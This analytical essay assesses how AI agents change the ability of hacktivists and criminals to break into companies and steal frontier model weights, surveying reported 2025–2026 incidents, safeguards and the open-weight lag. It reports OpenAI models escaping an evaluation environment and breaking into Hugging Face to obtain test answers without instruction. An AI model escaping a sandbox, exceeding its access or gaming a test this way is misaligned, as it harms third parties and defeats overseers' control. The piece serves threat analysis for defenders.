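Lapsus$ made up for modest technical skill by paying for access. A hacktivist can now also use an AI agent, a model that performs a long task by running programs and reacting to the results. RAND published its feasibility scores in 2024, before agents could carry out most of a break-in, so the scores may underestimate what one person can achieve.

### Break-ins during tests

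In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, and OpenAI had deliberately made them less likely to refuse. OpenAI (2026) reports that the models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers, though nobody had told them to attack the company. They used stolen credentials and zero-days, and took test solutions from Hugging Face's main database.

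Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but that the company found no sign of tampering with its public models. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models exploited at least three previously unknown flaws across the two companies' systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the agents performed tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, and Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. Over 48 hours, those events average about six a minute. By comparison, Phineas Fisher reported spending 100 hours over six weeks on the Hacking Team breach.

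People did little beyond setting up the test, but the models had advantages that a hacktivist would lack. One model was unreleased, and OpenAI supplied what it called a "substantial" amount of computing power, without giving a cost. The models also started inside OpenAI's research environment, so the incident is not evidence that they could have broken in from outside. A set of test answers is also tiny compared with a frontier model's weights. The intrusion is therefore strong evidence that AI can supply rare technical skill, but much weaker evidence that it can carry out a large theft.

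In the second test, three researchers at the security company Hacktron used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to look for a way into OpenAI. They began on 23 July, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026), two days after OpenAI had admitted its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Take Over OpenAI Staff Accounts* (2026) reports that they combined two flaws, took over several employees' accounts on ChatGPT and Codex (OpenAI's programming agent), and reached an internal code repository.

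The three researchers got this far in under 72 hours, or at most nine person-days. They spent less than $3,000 on AI, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems*, well within the $10,000 budget of an OC2 operation. They proposed a harmless code change to prove they had access, then reported the flaws and stopped. OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the report and later paid them $6,500.

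Hacktron's result should worry AI companies, because a small team got into OpenAI's private code from outside, quickly and cheaply. But the team were professional researchers who could judge which of Claude's leads to pursue, and an amateur with the same model might have wasted the money. Companies also keep their model weights outside the code repository, under stricter controls. Because the researchers stopped voluntarily, nobody knows whether they could have got past those controls, or how soon OpenAI would have noticed them.

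### What criminals and spies have done

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude against about 30 targets and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work. People chose the targets, built the system that ran the attacks and made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign. In the extortion cases Anthropic described in August 2025, people still directed the operations throughout.

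By 2026, criminals were giving agents a similar amount of work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers several suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters. One affiliate broke into a software supplier and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another case, the attackers went from one stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Jeremy Hammond took nine days to go from one database to full control of Stratfor, though the two networks may have been very different.

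The affiliates also took more than a terabyte of data, about the reported size of Claude's weights, from one technology company. A criminal with AI tools can therefore move that much data out of a company that does not limit or monitor its outgoing traffic closely enough.

Other attackers used AI to reach more victims:

- Ahmed (2026), in *Open-Source AI Agents Breach 27 Companies, Steal 600,000 Credit Card Records*, reports findings by the company Gambit Security. The attackers also installed software on retail websites to steal customers' card details.
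- Claims Journal (2026) reports that hackers stole 150 gigabytes from the Mexican government, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. It also mentions a small group that used AI to break into more than 600 firewalls in dozens of countries.
- CloudSEK's *React2Keys* describes the theft of over 50,000 credentials from more than 19,000 victims' servers. Arghire (2026), in *React2Keys Campaign Steals 50,000 Credentials via React2Shell Exploitation*, puts the number of organisations at over 400.

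According to *AI-Powered React2Keys Campaign Stole 50,000 Credentials From 400 Organizations* (Faisal, 2026), the thefts took only ten days, from 9 to 19 November 2026. AI did much of the work, but the security industry had catalogued the main flaw in 2025, and the attackers succeeded on servers whose owners had not installed the fix. Like LulzSec, they stole from whatever systems were vulnerable, but on a far larger scale.

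Nobody has established why the hackers wanted the Mexican government's data. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* attributes the breaches of nine agencies to a small group, while Claims Journal refers to a single hacker. Gambit Security did not think a foreign government was involved. A political motive is possible, but without better evidence the case does not count as hacktivism.

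Some criminals got much less from AI. A Russian-speaking gang that used Aurora ransomware got into seven companies' networks before it turned to Cursor's AI agent, according to International Business Times UK's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Told Cursor AI It Was a 'Test'* (2026). Many of the agent's commands failed until the hackers refined their instructions. A Gambit Security researcher quoted in eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* thought the agent had made them "30, 40, 50 percent faster". A speedup of that size is useful, but it would not make a weak group into a strong one.

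At the other extreme, BGR's *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* describes a person who gave the agents little input and let them do the hacking. The contrast may partly reflect the victims' defences. It also means that how much of the work a person does is a poor measure of danger. Anthropic found that a person had directed every step in several of the most serious compromises it investigated. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, so they probably make AI look more effective than it is in the average attack.

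### The hacktivist who used Claude

Evidence about hacktivists themselves is thin. The best example comes from Anthropic, which found a single French-speaking person using Claude in the spring of 2026 to target European political parties, think tanks, media organisations and their software suppliers. The hacktivist tried to break into 42 organisations and got into at least 14. They took an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of data, including records of party members and donors, a mailbox of 15,000 messages and student applications, some of them from children.

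The hacktivist combined this material with data from older breaches and built a search engine on a hidden website, where visitors could look up people connected with the targeted political movement by name. The hackers who stole Russian data in 2022 had left such work to journalists, but this hacktivist did everything alone, from the thefts to publication.

| | Phineas Fisher at Hacking Team | Columbia hacker | French-speaking hacktivist |
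|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2015 | 2025 | 2026 |
| People | Apparently one | Apparently one | One |
| Organisations entered | 1 | 1 | At least 14 |
| Time | 44 days inside | 39 days or more inside | About a month for the whole campaign |
| Data taken | About 400 GB | About 460 GB, according to the hacker | 12–26 GB |

The comparison suggests that AI increased the number of victims much more than the size of each theft. The hacktivist took an average of one or two gigabytes per organisation. A terabyte of weights would be roughly 40 to 80 times as large as everything they took. Small thefts can still matter, because many valuable files are small, but the hacktivist got no practice in moving a very large file out of a well-guarded system.

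The hacktivist used a zero-day in the publishing software WordPress against at least four websites. Claude helped them write and correct the exploit in a single session. Phineas Fisher had spent two weeks looking for a flaw in Hacking Team's device, though the device may have been a much harder target. A zero-day used to be a fairly good sign that an attacker had rare skill or money, but it is less reliable now because a model can supply the skill.

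Anthropic concluded that AI was turning "low-level" hacktivists into "advanced persistent threats", a term security companies usually reserve for skilled, well-resourced groups that stay inside networks for a long time. That conclusion goes further than this case supports. Anthropic does not name the victims or describe their defences, and a political party's website is probably easier to enter than an AI company's servers. It is also impossible to say how much Claude added, because it is unclear how capable the hacktivist was before using it. Still, Anthropic could see the person's requests to Claude, so its account deserves more trust than a hacktivist group's own announcement.

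Two other cases add little. FunkSec's ransomware appeared to be partly AI-written, which is evidence that AI can help an inexperienced group produce software, but not that AI got the group into anyone's network. A person known as Martha Root reportedly used chatbots against a white supremacist dating site in 2025. Chatbots can help an activist deceive a site's members through conversation, but breaking into a company requires a different ability.

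### What AI supplies for a theft of weights

AI has changed finding flaws more than any other requirement. Anthropic investigated a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates, that ran AI agents continuously to search for weaknesses. In one month, one of the group's systems produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in network appliances. Hacking Team had left an appliance of this general kind connected to the internet. Some of the group's findings may have been false alarms, but even a few real ones would have been remarkable for students to find in 2015.

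Stealing model weights will probably require exploiting several flaws, because a leading developer has more than one layer of defence. AI also helps with attacks of this kind. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, built realistic simulations of a corporate network. Epoch AI reports that Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could both take them over completely and consistently. The institute estimated that the same attacks would take human experts several working days.

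AI also writes hacking tools. GhostSec's first ransomware could not encrypt a file, a mistake that a current coding model would probably catch. The French-speaking hacktivist built programs for scanning, stealing passwords and searching data, apparently without help from other programmers. Having nobody who could write reliable software could once hold a hacktivist group back, but it is much less of an obstacle in 2026.

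Agents can also work day and night. Phineas Fisher could spend little more than two hours a day inside Hacking Team, and NB65's members had jobs. Someone in the same position can now give an agent instructions before work and check the results in the evening. The agent can read what it finds, too. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude sorted stolen data by intelligence value, a task that had occupied several members of AntiSec. At an AI company, an agent could search years of messages for the few that mention where the weights are.

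AI tools make money less important. Hacktron's AI costs were modest, and a hacktivist willing to steal can avoid even those. The French-speaking hacktivist ran the whole campaign on stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use a customer's paid AI account. *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that victims also paid for most of the React2Keys campaign. A hacktivist can therefore have the labour of a larger team without its budget. But stolen keys would not pay for a bribe as large as RAND expects from an OC3 operation.

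### What it does not supply

AI hacking tools can't speed up copying over a connection whose bandwidth the developer has deliberately limited. An agent might find a flaw that lets it bypass the limit, but if it doesn't, the attacker may still need to go undetected for about three months to copy a terabyte.

AI hacking tools have a mixed record of avoiding detection. Anthropic's report describes a Russian espionage group that used agents to test its malware against security products and rebuild it until they no longer recognised it. That would defeat defences that rely on recognising known programs. It would help less against monitoring for unusual behaviour, because an agent working at full speed behaves very unusually. At Hugging Face, an AI-based system detected the intrusion by connecting several suspicious signals.

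Agents also make mistakes that a careful person might avoid. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* describes an intrusion at an Australian utility in which Claude changed a firewall's settings and the firewall stopped responding. In other cases, AI left descriptions and labels inside victims' systems that could have revealed the attack. Claude sometimes invented credentials during the 2025 espionage campaign. Trying a false password carries little risk on an ordinary website, but on a server that holds model weights it might set off an alarm.

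Patience therefore also requires judging when to wait. Hammond put off a check because it was business hours at Stratfor and the company's staff might notice. An agent could follow a rule to work slowly or only at night, but somebody has to know that the rule is necessary and accept the delay. The criminals who attacked about 30 AI companies in four days chose speed instead. According to Anthropic, they wanted access to an unreleased Claude model and tried more than a dozen approaches, all of which failed.

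That attempt is the closest known case to an AI-assisted attack on a frontier model. The criminals wanted to use the model and may not have wanted its weights. Their methods did work on a weaker target, a supplier from which they obtained AI keys. They also targeted an average of seven or eight companies a day, which left little time for each. Their failure does not rule out success by a group that spends months on a single developer.

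An insider is harder for AI tools to replace. A model can write a convincing message to an employee, but the employee still needs a reason to risk prison. None of the AI-assisted campaigns above is known to have recruited someone with access to model weights. An agent that took over two employees' accounts might not need a willing insider, though physical security keys should make that difficult.

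AI may make a hacktivist easier to identify. Anyone who attacks through a hosted model sends a detailed record of the operation to the company that runs it. An attacker who uses stolen keys hides who is paying, but the company can still see the requests. Anthropic learned some attackers' aliases and languages, and found that two were students who probably lived in Changsha. Gambit Security obtained the Aurora gang's conversations with Cursor, and CloudSEK found the React2Keys attackers' own logs. Police could use such records as they used LulzSec's chat logs.

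A person who runs an open-weight model on their own computers avoids sharing those records, but they can still reveal their identity in other ways, as Hammond did.

AI can reduce the number of people in a hacktivist operation who have to trust each other. That may matter more than the fact that it can't make strangers trustworthy. With AI, a hacktivist who has good judgement and one trusted partner has much less reason to take risks with strangers.

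Together these changes bring a lone hacktivist closer to the capability of a small professional team when the target is an ordinary company. They help less with stealing frontier model weights, where access and time are more likely to be the obstacles. For example, Claude's help would not have put the French-speaking hacktivist on the list of people authorized to access the weights.

### Bans, safeguards and defenders

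AI companies can cut off attackers who use their models. Anthropic banned accounts in the cases it investigated and shared intelligence with the authorities, but a provider can ban an account only after it notices suspicious activity. The French-speaking hacktivist kept going for a month, partly because requests made with stolen keys were mixed in with the real owners' requests.

Providers also restrict their strongest models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models, and the attackers it caught had used the less capable Haiku, Sonnet and Opus families. The restrictions seem to be working, at least on the activity Anthropic can see. But they do not stop attackers from breaking in with weaker models. Hacktron used an Opus model to reach OpenAI's code, and a hacktivist used one to enter 14 organisations.

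Safeguards can also hinder defenders. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the providers' filters blocked the material because it contained real attack commands. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. Defenders who wait until an attack to find out which models will help may lose the time AI could have saved them.

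In *The Defender's Window*, Brockman, OpenAI's president, argues that AI may shift the economics of cybersecurity "in ways that fundamentally advantage defenders". He expects models to find old flaws, write more secure code and help prove mathematically that software is safe. OpenAI would profit if companies bought its models for this work, but the argument has some support. Epoch AI found that people were disclosing and fixing many more serious flaws, and thought the strongest restricted models had so far mainly helped defenders.

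A leading AI developer is unusually well placed to benefit from AI hacking tools. It has its best models before anyone else, can give them access to its own code, and employs people who can act on what they find, while an attacker has to discover the same flaws from outside. Yet a defender has to fix every important weakness, and the Hacktron researchers found two that OpenAI had missed. AI that finds flaws faster also will not protect an organisation that is slow to repair them. The React2Keys victims had a fix available and did not use it.

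### How long the strongest tools stay restricted

Bans and filters don't work on a model that a hacktivist has downloaded. In July 2026, Epoch AI cited evaluations that placed GLM-5.2's hacking ability between that of two Claude models released four to seven months before it. In October, it estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity. The gap it found in general ability was four months, which suggests that hacking is one of the areas where closed models have kept a larger lead.

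If the October estimate holds, open-weight models would match GPT-5.6 Sol's hacking ability by about February 2027, seven months after the Hugging Face intrusion. They might take longer, because Epoch AI considered Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol a large jump from the earlier trend. Matching Sol might also not be enough to repeat the intrusion, since OpenAI's stronger prototype took part in it. Developers can weaken a model's hacking ability before release, as Moonshot did. Users might restore that ability with further training, though this would probably be harder than removing the model's refusals.

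Running an agent for days also takes a lot of expensive hardware. A group with a few thousand dollars could rent machines for a short operation, but keeping an agent running for a three-month theft would cost much more, unless the group used a smaller model or stole the computing power.

Defenders have about half a year to use the strongest models before every hacktivist can get a similar one for free. Leading AI developers will probably use much of that time well. The companies that host their models or hold their data may be slower, and a supplier such as Fireworks can have model weights on its machines. A hacktivist with a free model in 2027 would therefore probably have a better chance of stealing weights from a supplier than from the company that trained them.
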